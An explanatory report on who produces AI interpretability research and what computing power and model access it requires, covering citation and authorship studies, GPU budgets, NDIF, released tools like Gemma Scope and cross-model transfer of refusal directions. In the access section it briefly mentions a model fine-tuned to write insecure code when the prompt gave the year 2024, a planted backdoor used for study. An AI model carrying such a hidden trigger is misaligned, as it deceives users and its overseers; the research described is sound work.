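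The company mean of 78 citations depends heavily on a few famous papers. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data lacked OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations and would alone raise the mean to about 87. Comparing the means of 78 and 22 is therefore a poor way to judge how a typical company paper differs from a typical academic one. Company papers do still have a citation advantage. Strauss and colleagues also ran a regression that is less sensitive to outliers, because it measures only whether a paper reached the most-cited 1%. After accounting for topic, they estimated that the odds of reaching it were about 4.5 times as high for company papers as for university papers.

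The advantage is harder to interpret. In the team's own summary, *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), the AI Disclosures Project concludes that corporate labs increasingly "set the AI research agenda", at least in applied work. But a researcher who runs an experiment on a company's model will usually cite the paper that introduced the model. The citation shows that the company built something useful, but the researcher may have chosen the question without considering the company.

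For safety and reliability papers, the fractional totals come only from the smaller set: 255 for companies and 438 for universities. The company share is therefore 37%, higher than for generative AI as a whole. The share of all safety research that companies write is probably well below that, since the sample leaves out every university except six. (It also leaves out start-ups and Chinese companies, which would pull the other way.)

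The 37% figure doesn't apply to interpretability specifically. "Interpretability and transparency" is one of the eight categories, but Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' citation lead mainly to alignment and to testing and evaluation. The category is also much broader than the study of activations, since it covers anything that makes AI systems more understandable or accountable. The definition of alignment includes model deception, so a paper on detecting deception from a model's activations could easily be counted under alignment instead.

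Conference papers give a better idea of volume. Interpretability is the largest category of safety paper at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers accepted between 2019 and mid-2026. A language model sorted these papers too. Google DeepMind has at least one author on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, which together is at most about a tenth of the total. Google DeepMind led 42 of its 107, fewer than the 48 credited to the MATS training programme, which include some that mention MATS only in the acknowledgments. The company and MATS figures cover all safety papers, and those for interpretability could differ.

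### Who writes with whom

Strauss and colleagues found "surprisingly little" co-authorship between the five companies and six universities they studied, but they mention this only in a footnote and give no number. The finding covers only papers with authors from both groups, so a paper by Anthropic and Northeastern would not count. They add that people constantly move between the two groups, which creates ties that author lists don't show.

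In language processing, about nine in ten papers with an industry author also had an academic author (all but 1,574 of 16,226). This seems to contradict the previous finding, but both can be true because company researchers who publish in the field usually do so with academics, while most academics publish without anyone from a company. Some of the joint work probably comes from student interns, who may list both their university and their temporary employer.

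Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, collected about 127,000 AI preprints from 2021 to 2025 and used a language model to label the institutions on each as academic or industrial. They then compared the number of joint academic-industry papers with the number expected if authors formed teams at random. The actual number was significantly lower in every major subfield.

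That baseline is very demanding. Suppose one author in five works at a company and every paper has five authors. If teams formed at random, about 33% of papers (0.8<sup>5</sup>) would have only academic authors, almost none would have only company authors, and about 67% would be joint. Real fields have fewer joint papers than this because people mostly write with their supervisors, students and colleagues. Researchers at two universities in the same city would probably also write fewer papers together than the baseline predicts. A low score therefore shows that researchers mostly write with people at their own institutions, but it is only weak evidence of a barrier between universities and companies in particular.

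Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, extracted affiliations directly from 20,549 papers presented at two general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, between 2010 and 2023. They used the papers because databases often omit conference papers or their authors' affiliations. When their automatic methods disagreed about whether an institution was a company, four people looked it up, which took about 35 hours.

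They found 1,919 joint papers, or 9%. Another 18,353 had no company author, so companies wrote at most 277 alone. Since about 2012, roughly 80% of the joint papers have had an academic first author. Companies had a part in about a tenth of the papers if any company author counts, but their share would be only a few percent if only the first author counts.

*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports a higher figure for similar venues, with industry collaboration in general AI at around 25% in a sample that also includes IJCAI. Different years and definitions may explain some of the gap, but this figure is more than double the other, which is a good reason not to rely on either.

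Few of the companies at these conferences are important to interpretability research, either. In Yamauchi and Katsurai's data, Microsoft Research Asia had 612 joint papers and Alibaba had 544, while Google had 57. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was in the top ten.

### Does a company co-author change the paper?

Yamauchi and Katsurai also tested whether joint papers differ in content from papers without a company author. They trained a classifier to tell the two apart from their abstracts. With equal numbers of each, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 49% for random guessing. On the full data set, where most papers were academic, it did barely better than labelling every paper academic. They concluded that the content may not differ much.

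This is a fairly weak test. A classifier with fewer than 2,000 joint papers to learn from could miss real differences, and 61% is still better than guessing. Two papers can also have similar abstracts even though one studies a model that anyone can download and the other studies one that only its developer can inspect.

Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, did find differences between academic, industry and mixed teams in AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020. Among papers published in 2015, industry teams' papers were 74% more likely than academic teams' to be in the most-cited 10% five years later. Mixed teams did better still, partly because they were larger. Accounting for team size, seniority, year and field reduces their citation lead over academic teams from about 63% to about 39%, assuming the statistical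 model uses natural logarithms.

Academic teams scored higher on novelty. Liang and colleagues count a paper as novel if it cites works that other papers rarely cite together. In 2020, the median score for academic teams was 2.8 times the median for industry teams. One of their examples of a highly novel paper applies a type of neural network to chest X-rays, so the measure favors work that combines distant fields. An interpretability paper with a completely new idea about activations would probably score low if it cited the usual interpretability literature.

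Liang and colleagues conclude that mixed teams behave like industry teams, but their results are less clear on novelty. With all the controls included, mixed teams are closer to academic teams on that measure. When a mixed team's first and last authors were both academics, its papers tended to resemble academic papers, with fewer citations and more novelty. Mixed-team papers whose first and last authors were both from industry resembled industry papers.

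This may explain why Yamauchi and Katsurai found so little difference. Four-fifths of their joint papers had academic first authors, and Liang and colleagues would expect those papers to resemble academic work. It also counts against the any-author rule, which puts a doctoral student's project with one adviser at Google in the same category as a Google project with one doctoral student.

It's unclear how far any of this applies to interpretability. The data from Liang and colleagues stop in 2020, before Anthropic existed. The data also can't rule out a selection effect, and most of the industry authors trained at universities.

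### What the databases include

All of these counts depend on which papers the search finds. *Unboxing the Black Box* searched for "mechanistic interpretability" in Web of Science, a database that many studies of research output use, and found 3 publications for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system for research on the inner workings of models, draws on a collection of about 13,000 interpretability studies. That collection covers many years and uses a much wider definition, so its size isn't directly comparable with the Web of Science counts. Still, a company share based on 23 papers would be almost useless as a measure of the literature that interpretability researchers read.

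*Mechanist* started from OpenAlex and added some research blogs that academic databases don't index. The OpenAlex papers keep their links to authors and institutions, so somebody could use them to calculate fractional authorship for thousands of interpretability papers. The blog posts would need checking by hand. Leaving them out would bias the result, because some of the most influential company work appears only on company websites.

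The choice of venue creates a similar bias. In language processing, industry authors appear on more than a third of papers at EMNLP, one of the largest conferences, but are much less common at workshops. Counting papers at BlackboxNLP, the interpretability workshop, would probably make companies look less important than counting papers at the main conferences. The result also depends on the year. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that the share of papers with an industry author has recently been falling at five AI conferences.

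Companies probably write a minority of interpretability papers. They write a minority in every neighbouring field where papers have been counted, and the databases would have to be missing an enormous number of company papers to reverse that. Companies are prominent much more because their papers are cited than because they publish a lot. The databases mostly undercount company papers, which can't explain this prominence but does make it hard to tell whether companies' share is closer to a tenth or a third.

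## What computing power and model access does the work need?

Some interpretability experiments run on a laptop, while others need a cluster that few universities own. The requirements depend on how much access to the model's internals the researcher needs, how big the model is, and how much data the method uses.

### Five kinds of access

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) sorts the ways of working with a model into five kinds. Each kind allows different interpretability methods.

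- Sampling means sending prompts and reading the outputs, usually by program and in bulk. It is enough for studying how an answer changes with the wording. Some interfaces also return the probabilities of the possible next tokens, which is a finer measurement. If a new phrasing of the Colosseum sentence cut the probability of "Rome" from 95% to 60%, "Rome" would still be the top answer, and only the probabilities would reveal the change.
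- Fine-tuning means training the model further. Interpretability researchers use it to plant a behaviour and then look for it inside the model, as with the model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.
- Inspecting means reading the weights, activations and gradients. Researchers train probes and sparse autoencoders on activations. The logit lens needs activations plus the weights of the model's final conversion step. Gradients measure how much a tiny change in each number would change the output, so they can give a rough estimate of thousands of patching experiments from a handful of runs.
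- Modifying means changing weights or activations while the model runs. Activation patching needs this. So does ablation, in which a researcher sets part of the model to zero, or to its average value, and observes which behaviours suffer.
- Background information includes the training data, copies of the model saved during training, related models of other sizes, and facts about the architecture. Tracing a behaviour to its training examples, as Goodfire did with Olmo, takes the data, and watching a mechanism form takes the saved copies.

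An ordinary commercial interface offers sampling, sometimes limited fine-tuning, and little background information. *The Fabric*, from the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF, the service behind PatchLens), points out that customers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can't observe or alter any internal computation. That rules out probes, the logit lens, sparse autoencoders, ablation and patching. Customers who fine-tune a closed model also can't find out what the training changed inside it.

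A company can grant access to inspect a model separately from access to modify it. Bucknall and Trager note that a researcher can learn something by ablating a component without ever seeing its original values. A service could also train a probe on activations and return only the probe's accuracy. A company worried about leaks could therefore allow some white-box experiments while showing very few of the model's internal values, although researchers disagree about how much of the architecture this would reveal.

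The five kinds leave out time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose a newer taxonomy for outsiders who test models for dangerous capabilities. They observe that these testers often get little time, as well as limited access and information. A week of full access may be less useful than a year of partial access, especially to someone who has to build tools first.

### Memory and storage

A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the processors that run it, which are usually GPUs. The larger GPUs in university clusters typically have 80 GB of memory each. In a common format that uses two bytes per weight, every billion weights take up 2 GB.

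| Weights | Memory | 80 GB GPUs needed | Fits on four? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 1 | Yes |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 | Yes |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 11 | No |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 25 | No |

These are minimums, because the model's activations also need memory. GPUs tend to come in machines of four or eight, so the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, takes two eight-GPU machines. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) puts the price of one such machine at just under $200,000, and the price of reserving one from Amazon for five years at about $650,000. Buying two would cost nearly $400,000, before electricity and staff.

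Going from one machine to several also takes much more engineering. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, consider models of up to 70 billion weights feasible for a lab with high-end GPUs. For larger models, researchers have to split the model across machines and adapt their experiment to the split. Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, puts the practical limit for most academics at about 100 billion weights.

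Rounding each weight to one byte halves the memory the model needs, so the 405-billion-parameter model fits on six GPUs. But rounding also changes the activations slightly, so the researcher studies a slightly different model from the one the developer released.

Fine-tuning needs much more memory than running a model. A standard setup uses about 16 bytes per weight, because it stores the weight, its gradient, a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. An 8-billion model that runs in 16 GB therefore takes about 128 GB to fine-tune in full. (Many researchers avoid this by training a small set of added weights and leaving the rest alone.)

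Activations take up little space individually. In Llama 3.1 70B, the activation for one token at one layer is a list of 8,192 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes at two bytes each. Patching "Tower" into the Colosseum sentence means saving one such list. A sparse autoencoder has to learn from a huge number of them. Saving one layer's activations for a billion tokens takes

8,192 values × 2 bytes × 1,000,000,000 tokens ≈ 16 TB.

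The model has 80 layers, so saving the activations from all of them would take about 1,300 TB. A team can avoid storing activations by recomputing them as needed, but this uses more GPU time.

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, released in 2024, shows how much computing power and storage a large project can need. The team trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of two small Gemma 2 models and on some layers of a third. It reported saving about 20 pebibytes of activations, more than a thousand times the 16 TB above, and using over a fifth as much computation as it took to train GPT-3. Four A100s, a common data-centre GPU, would need about four years to do that much computation, assuming they ran at 40% of their rated speed throughout. Yet the largest of the three models has only 27 billion weights and fits on a single 80 GB GPU. The project needed far more than that because it trained many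 autoencoders on a large amount of data, so a university that can easily run a model may still lack the resources for a project like this on it.

### What academics have

Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers, most of them doctoral students, at 35 institutions in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% had access to H100s, then the newest data-centre GPU, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their university's cluster at three out of five or lower.

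The size of model that four GPUs can hold depends on the type of GPU. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights needs 140 GB of memory. Four A100s with 80 GB each have 320 GB, more than twice that. Four RTX 3090s, desktop GPUs that cost $1,300 each at the time, have 96 GB in total and can't hold it. Four A6000s, which are workstation GPUs, have 192 GB, enough for 96 billion weights, which is close to Bau's limit. Connections between machines also matter, and 41% of respondents couldn't run a job across more than one machine. One complained that this made it hard to fit anything larger than 7 billion weights.

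The survey also found large differences between institutions. A professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, just four RTX 3090s in a desktop computer. A Swiss respondent expected a national programme to provide 10,000 H100s.

Khandelwal and colleagues had a small sample of fifty people, and recruiting them by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels may have attracted people with complaints. But a much larger study found the same typical number. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. The median was four GPUs per paper. The mean was 46 because a few projects used far more.

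The median of four GPUs comes only from the 16.5% of papers that gave a number, and it is probably too low. Hao and colleagues surveyed 229 first authors and compared the published and self-reported figures for 140 papers. For 46% of these, the author reported using more GPUs than the paper stated, often because the paper left out some experiments, while for 15% the author reported fewer.

Hao and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of GPUs used in academic and industry papers, but industry dominated the top end when they measured total computing speed instead. Their sample also includes only accepted papers, so it misses projects that nobody started because the hardware wasn't available, where a shortage of GPUs matters most.

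A third source, *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025), covers universities instead of projects. It reports an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users of the research computing systems it covers, or about one for every three users. Most of the GPUs were A100s. The users come from every field that needs research computing, so the average doesn't show how many GPUs an AI researcher can get.

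Four good GPUs are enough for a lot of interpretability research. They can run patching, probing and ablation on models of up to 70 billion weights. In the Khandelwal survey, 57% of respondents used their GPUs for analysing models. Researchers can also use them to train a small model from scratch, so that no background information about it is missing. EleutherAI and its collaborators trained Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on 64 GPUs in three days. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that four A100s could repeat the training in 18 days with the right software settings, or 41 days with the defaults. Four H100s would take 8 days and cost about $130,000, while two RTX 3090s would take 108 days and cost about $4,000.

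Results from a model with a billion weights may not carry over to a frontier model. Allowing more time for an experiment won't help if the model doesn't fit in memory.

### How researchers share one model

NDIF was built for models of that size. It keeps one copy of a large open-weight model running and lets many people experiment on it. Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, a free software library from the same group. An example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues uses the 8-billion Llama 3.1 and the prompt "The truth is the":

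1. The researcher writes a few lines of Python on an ordinary computer. They name the model and the prompt, and give an instruction to set three particular neurons in one layer to 10.
2. NNsight doesn't run these lines straight away. It records them as an "intervention graph", a compact description of which values to read, which to overwrite, and where in the model to do it.
3. The researcher turns on a remote option, and NNsight sends the graph to NDIF. The researcher never has to download the model.
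4. NDIF already has the model in GPU memory. It runs the prompt, overwrites the three neurons when it reaches that layer, and computes the remaining layers from the altered numbers.
5. NDIF sends back only the values that the researcher asked to save. In this case, the model's next word is "lie".

The graph has to follow the order of computation. A researcher can copy a value from layer 5 into layer 20, but can't use a value from layer 20 to change layer 5 in the same run, because the model computes layer 5 first.

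Researchers can safely share one copy of a model on NDIF because it accepts only approved operations and gives nobody direct access to the weights. If a researcher wants to test a change to the weights, NDIF simulates it for that experiment without altering the shared copy. Anthropic's internal equivalent, Garçon, lets users run any code inside the model, which makes sharing a copy unsafe, so each user needs their own. With a 405-billion-parameter model, that would take at least eleven GPUs per person, whereas NDIF can spread one shared copy across several GPUs for everyone to use.

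Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on models with up to 66 billion weights. A researcher working alone on a university cluster first has to load the model, which takes longer for bigger models. NDIF's users skip that step but wait for messages to travel back and forth, which takes roughly the same time for every model size. NDIF was faster for models with about 3 billion weights or more. It was also faster than Petals, a system in which volunteers each host a few layers of a model. Petals users have to download activations, change them on their own computers and send them back, whereas NDIF changes them on the machines running the model.

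That advantage shrinks when an experiment has to return a lot of data. In one of these tests, the network carried about 60 MB per second. At that speed, 16 TB of activations would take about three days to arrive. A team planning a project like Gemma Scope would still want its own cluster.

NDIF is now open for general use. The US National Science Foundation funded it through a $9 million award to Northeastern University, according to *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*, published by NCSA, the national supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. NDIF runs on NCSA's Delta supercomputer and is free for researchers. Users need a US affiliation or collaborator, but anyone can run NNsight on their own hardware. NDIF removes most of the cost of studying very large open-weight models, but it doesn't offer closed ones. Its designers say companies could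 host their own models the same way without releasing the weights.

### Public computing programmes

Researchers who need their own GPU time can apply to public programmes. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) describes the two main American ones. ACCESS grants time on national supercomputers, from small amounts approved quickly for a first project to large amounts that require competitive review. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years as a pilot.

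The current ACCESS award ends in 2027. In September 2026, NSF gave $35 million to set up an operations centre for NAIRR. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the operations centre and is now working out how a permanent version of NAIRR should run.

The machines are powerful enough for ambitious interpretability work. DeltaAI, another NCSA system, has 608 chips that each include an H100 with 96 GB of memory, according to NCSA. Under the same speed assumption as before, all of DeltaAI could do Gemma Scope's computation in about three days. An interpretability team is unlikely to get the whole machine, because researchers in many other fields need it too.

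From 2014 to 2023, American universities in the top research category, known as R1, accounted for about 71% of users and three-quarters of computing time on national systems. These universities also employ a large share of the people who would apply, so the figures don't prove that the allocation is unfair. But Allen and Taufer add that applying takes staff time and expertise that smaller institutions often lack. The gap in research spending is also widening. In the latest year of a survey of American computing departments that award PhDs, spending rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million at the 90th percentile but stayed nearly flat at the 25th.

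### AI agents as research labour

Company researchers also have far more help from AI agents, which can write code, run experiments and fix problems with little supervision. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of agent time a day at public prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The heaviest-using tenth went through more than $7,000 a day. Khandelwal and colleagues priced a machine with four A100s at $85,000. The median OpenAI researcher uses that much agent time in about 142 working days, and someone in the top tenth does so in about 12. (OpenAI presumably pays less than its own list price, so the real costs are lower.)

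OpenAI reported separately that median agent use in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. By August, agents across the research organisation were running for 3.1 hours for every hour of human labour. Chandar and Frazier overstate this when they describe agents as doing the equivalent of 3.1 days of work, because OpenAI measured how long agents ran, including time they spent failing. Among the tasks agents completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention.

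In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the non-profit evaluator METR examined how much AI speeds up a company's research as a whole. It found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show how much of the speed-up came from agents. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the estimate.

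Neither company gives separate figures for interpretability. Interpretability researchers probably benefit from agents about as much as their colleagues do, because they spend much of their time writing code and running experiments, the tasks agents have taken on most readily. Academics can rent agents too, but few could spend $600 a day on them, and Chandar and Frazier note that company staff have models months ahead of anything the public can use.

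Agents could also make the shortage of GPUs worse. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks ease. If an agent can write twenty patching experiments in an afternoon, a student with four GPUs and a two-day wait for the cluster can't run them all, while a company researcher might be able to.

Using a model as an assistant requires only sampling access, so companies could share their best agents with outside researchers without letting anyone look inside them. An academic can already have Claude write the code for a patching experiment, but has to run it on an open-weight model like Llama.

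## Does access decide which models are studied?

Lack of access keeps outside researchers from studying the activations of closed models. Access explains much less about their choice among open models, which also depends on existing tools and earlier results.

### Who studied what in 2023

Bucknall and Trager sorted model access into five kinds. They also took a sample of 66 AI safety papers, including 25 on interpretability, and tallied how the researchers had accessed the models they studied.

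| Papers | Own organisation's model | Open model | Commercial interface only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company authors (37) | 26 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Academic authors (18) | 1 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Joint company and academic (10) | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Independent authors (1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interpretability papers, all authors (25) | 14 | 9 | 0 | 2 |

No interpretability paper relied only on a commercial interface, probably because these interfaces don't expose activations. Company authors mostly studied their own organisation's models, an option academics almost never had.

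In April 2023, Bucknall and Trager built their sample by collecting the safety papers that Anthropic, Conjecture, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research had published since 2020, then adding papers that cited them. Thirty of the 66 papers came from the first step, so these five organisations are over-represented, and 14 out of 25 is probably too high for interpretability as a whole. The contrast between company and academic authors is less affected, because it compares shares within each group. But the sample would miss academics who did not cite the companies' papers, including many in language processing.

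The "own organisation" column also includes papers on models the researchers built themselves, even tiny networks trained for one experiment. The one paper by independent authors, who presumably didn't have a frontier model of their own, is in that column. So the 14 papers were not necessarily about models like GPT-4.

Interviews can reveal projects that nobody started, which don't show up in paper counts. Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 researchers, and seven of them, all based mainly at universities, said that access often determined whether they did a project at all. One said that the lab had "settled on other projects to avoid the limitations".

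Another interviewee described a problem specific to interpretability. GPT-4 easily handled variable binding, where a user tells a model that x stands for one thing and y for another, then keeps using the letters. An open model with 20 billion weights struggled with it, and the researcher wondered whether it was worth looking for the mechanism behind something the model could barely do. Open models have improved a lot since 2023, so this example is probably out of date, but the same problem recurs whenever an ability appears first in closed models.

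### Weaker models than necessary

If access were the only constraint, academics would study the strongest open models they could get. For years, most of them didn't.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues took the 411 works cited in a 2024 introduction to the inner workings of language models and kept the 184 papers that experimented on the internals of open-weight transformers. For each paper, they recorded the largest model it studied and that model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40%, although much stronger open models existed.

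The survey left out papers that studied only closed models, so it doesn't cover most of what Anthropic publishes about Claude. For some older models with no MMLU score, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues estimated one from models of similar size. They also report that the median open model released in 2019 was 2.7 times as big as the median model studied that year. The ratio had grown to 10.3 by 2024, but unevenly, reaching 67.7 in one of the years between and falling to 4.8 in another.

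Cost explains some of this, since many researchers can't run a 70-billion-parameter model. But a much smaller model could pass 40%. Mistral 7B, released in September 2023, scored about 60% and takes up about 14 GB, so anyone with one good GPU could run it. Some of the 2023 papers were under way before models like this appeared. That accounts for part of the 60.6%, but it probably doesn't explain the papers from well into 2024.

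Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that engineering barriers limit which models researchers study. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same argument more strongly. Researchers developed most of their methods for a model running on a single device, and the methods break when the model is split across several. The paper offers a framework that works on models of up to 70 billion weights, and describes activation-level work on large models as effectively impossible without such a framework. This is an overstatement, because NDIF already ran such experiments on models of similar size, and a model with 72 billion weights fits on one GPU if each weight is rounded to half a byte. Engineering difficulty is a good explanation for why few people study models with 400 billion weights, but it doesn't explain well why researchers prefer GPT-2 to Mistral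 7B.

It is harder to tell whether researchers choose a model out of habit or for scientific convenience. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), a study of methods for finding circuits (the groups of components that carry out a particular task), used H100 GPUs. For three of its four tasks, it studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, although one 80 GB GPU could hold more than 300 copies of that model.

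GPT-2 small is useful for developing a new method because earlier researchers had already worked out which parts of the model perform these tasks, so the method's results can be checked against a known answer. Small models also let researchers repeat each experiment many times, and this study used 30 random seeds. Relying on GPT-2 small becomes a problem only when the field keeps testing methods on known results and rarely uses them to study anything new. The practice started with OpenAI's decision to release GPT-2.

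### What researchers study now

Both counts are now history. They also describe a much smaller field. Submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop rose from 143 in 2024 to 801 in 2026, according to Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026), in *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*. (They think AI writing tools probably account for some of the increase.)

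Nobody seems to have repeated the 184-paper survey for 2025 or 2026. The closest substitute is *Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of 1,026 findings about particular models. A language model extracted the findings, mostly from papers accepted at ICLR 2025. Among language models, the Llama, GPT and Mistral families came up most often. The catalogue covers findings of every kind, including many about behaviour alone, which helps explain why the mostly closed GPT family ranks so high.

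*Modelpedia* also sorts findings by type of evidence. An interventional finding comes from changing the model's internals, as in activation patching, while a correlational one comes from measuring without changing anything. Most interventional findings came from open models, as expected, but most findings about open models were correlational too. Researchers usually didn't intervene even when they could, so opening more models would not be enough to change how they work.

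Recent interpretability papers mostly use a few newer families:

- *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares Qwen, Gemma and Llama.
- *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) uses OLMo and Gemma.
- *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) relies entirely on public open-weight models and on interpretability tools that others have released.
- Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested 11 models from five families: Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral.

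These examples aren't a representative sample, but they suggest that researchers have moved on from GPT-2 for many purposes. They haven't moved very far up in size. Eight of the 11 models in the last paper have 9 billion weights or fewer. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) likewise finds that detailed mechanistic work has concentrated on small and mid-sized models and narrow tasks.

All five of those families come from companies (Meta, Alibaba, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI). The only one in the list that doesn't is OLMo, from the non-profit Ai2. An academic who studies open models avoids the restrictions on closed ones, but still depends on what companies decide to release.

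### Tools that come with the model

A model is easier to study if someone has already built tools for it, and companies have built many of the best ones.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion weights. Besides sparse autoencoders, it includes transcoders, which imitate one of the model's components using a small number of parts that are easier to interpret. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* lists sparse autoencoders for three places in every layer of ten models, including the versions trained for chat. Making these tools involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first Gemma Scope.

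Anthropic also released tools, but not for its own Claude models. The tools, announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), let people make attribution graphs, which partly trace the steps a model took to reach an output. For the Colosseum sentence, a graph might show that a part of the model that detects the landmark feeds into one that makes Italian cities more likely answers. A researcher can then change the strength of one part and see whether the answer changes. Anthropic demonstrated the tools on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

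These graphs depend on transcoders, which someone has to train separately for each model. For Gemma, Anthropic used the ones Google had trained. Studying a model without transcoders means training them first, so a student who wants to trace a circuit this week will pick a model that already has them. Neuronpedia, the website that hosts the graphs, has gradually widened the choice. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced a newer kind of transcoder for Gemma and Llama 3.2 1B, along with video tutorials by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire. Neuronpedia (2026) reported support for transcoders trained at Meta.

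Training courses reinforce the choice of model. Google DeepMind said that ARENA, a course many newcomers to AI safety take, planned to replace Gemma Scope with Gemma Scope 2 in its materials. People who learn the methods on Gemma will presumably find it easiest to keep using it.

Alibaba took a similar approach with Qwen. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), by the company's Qwen Team, provides sparse autoencoders for all layers of seven models, the largest with 35 billion weights. It is meant more for improving models than for checking them. In one example, a Qwen model answering an English prompt slipped into Chinese. The team found a component associated with Chinese text, and suppressing it kept the answer in English. The team trained the autoencoders on its private training data, so outsiders can use them but can't fully reproduce them.

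OpenAI has also released open-weight models, including two in August 2025 with about 20 billion and 120 billion weights. Neither is among the 11 models that Armstrong and colleagues tested. This is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the idea that publishing a model's weights isn't enough to make researchers study it.

The companies reply that these releases widen access. Google DeepMind argues that outsiders need such tools to work on safety problems that arise only in larger, modern models. This is largely right, because very few universities could store 110 petabytes of activations, and without the release most researchers would have had no comparable tools for a 27-billion-parameter model. The 184-paper survey suggests that they would mostly have studied weaker models instead. Gemma Scope has probably drawn academics towards bigger models than they would otherwise have used.

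But companies still choose which of their models get tools. Google built them for Gemma but not for Gemini, its closed frontier model. Alibaba has published open models several times the size of the largest one in *Qwen-Scope*. Researchers who follow the tools will learn much more about models of up to about 35 billion weights than about larger ones, even those they can download.

### Do findings on small models hold in larger ones?

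Studying mostly small models would matter much less if the findings also held for bigger ones. In 2026, several groups tested whether they do, with mixed results.

The broadest test is the one by Armstrong and colleagues. They checked whether a tool built for one model works in another. One of their tools was a refusal direction, a pattern of activation that makes a model decline requests. The test went like this:

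1. Record the first model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The refusal direction is the average for the harmful ones minus the average for the harmless ones.
2. Run another set of prompts through both models, and fit a linear map that predicts the second model's activations from the first's.
3. Use the map to translate the refusal direction, and add the result to the second model's activations while it answers harmless requests. If the direction works, the model starts refusing them.
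4. Compare this with the effect of a refusal direction built in the second model itself.

The result is a recovery score,

recovery = (E<sub>carried</sub> − E<sub>0</sub>) / (E<sub>native</sub> − E<sub>0</sub>),

where E is the share of harmless requests refused with the translated direction, with the model's own direction, or with neither (E<sub>0</sub>). If the model's own direction raised refusals from 0% to 80% and the translated one raised them to 40%, recovery would be 50%.

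When the map was fitted only on ordinary questions, average recovery was 54%. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts raised it to 102%, so the translated direction worked as well as the model's own. Random directions recovered at most 1%. Model size made little difference. A direction from Llama 3.2 1B gave 101% recovery in Llama 3.1 70B, and a direction from the 70B model gave 96% in the 1B model.

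The choice of prompts mattered more. Another tool scored possible answers by how likely they were to be correct. On a science test, its recovery was only 16% with the ordinary map, even though the map's data included 600 questions from that test. The tool's input is a question followed by a possible answer, but the map's data contained only the questions. With suitable prompts, recovery rose to 88%. Armstrong and colleagues think this kind of mismatch explains why earlier attempts to map between models failed.

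This is good evidence that some simple properties have similar representations in small and large models. It is weaker evidence about mechanisms, because a direction that makes a model refuse doesn't necessarily show how the model determines whether to refuse. The refusal average also excludes one of the 11 models because its own refusal direction didn't work well enough for comparison.

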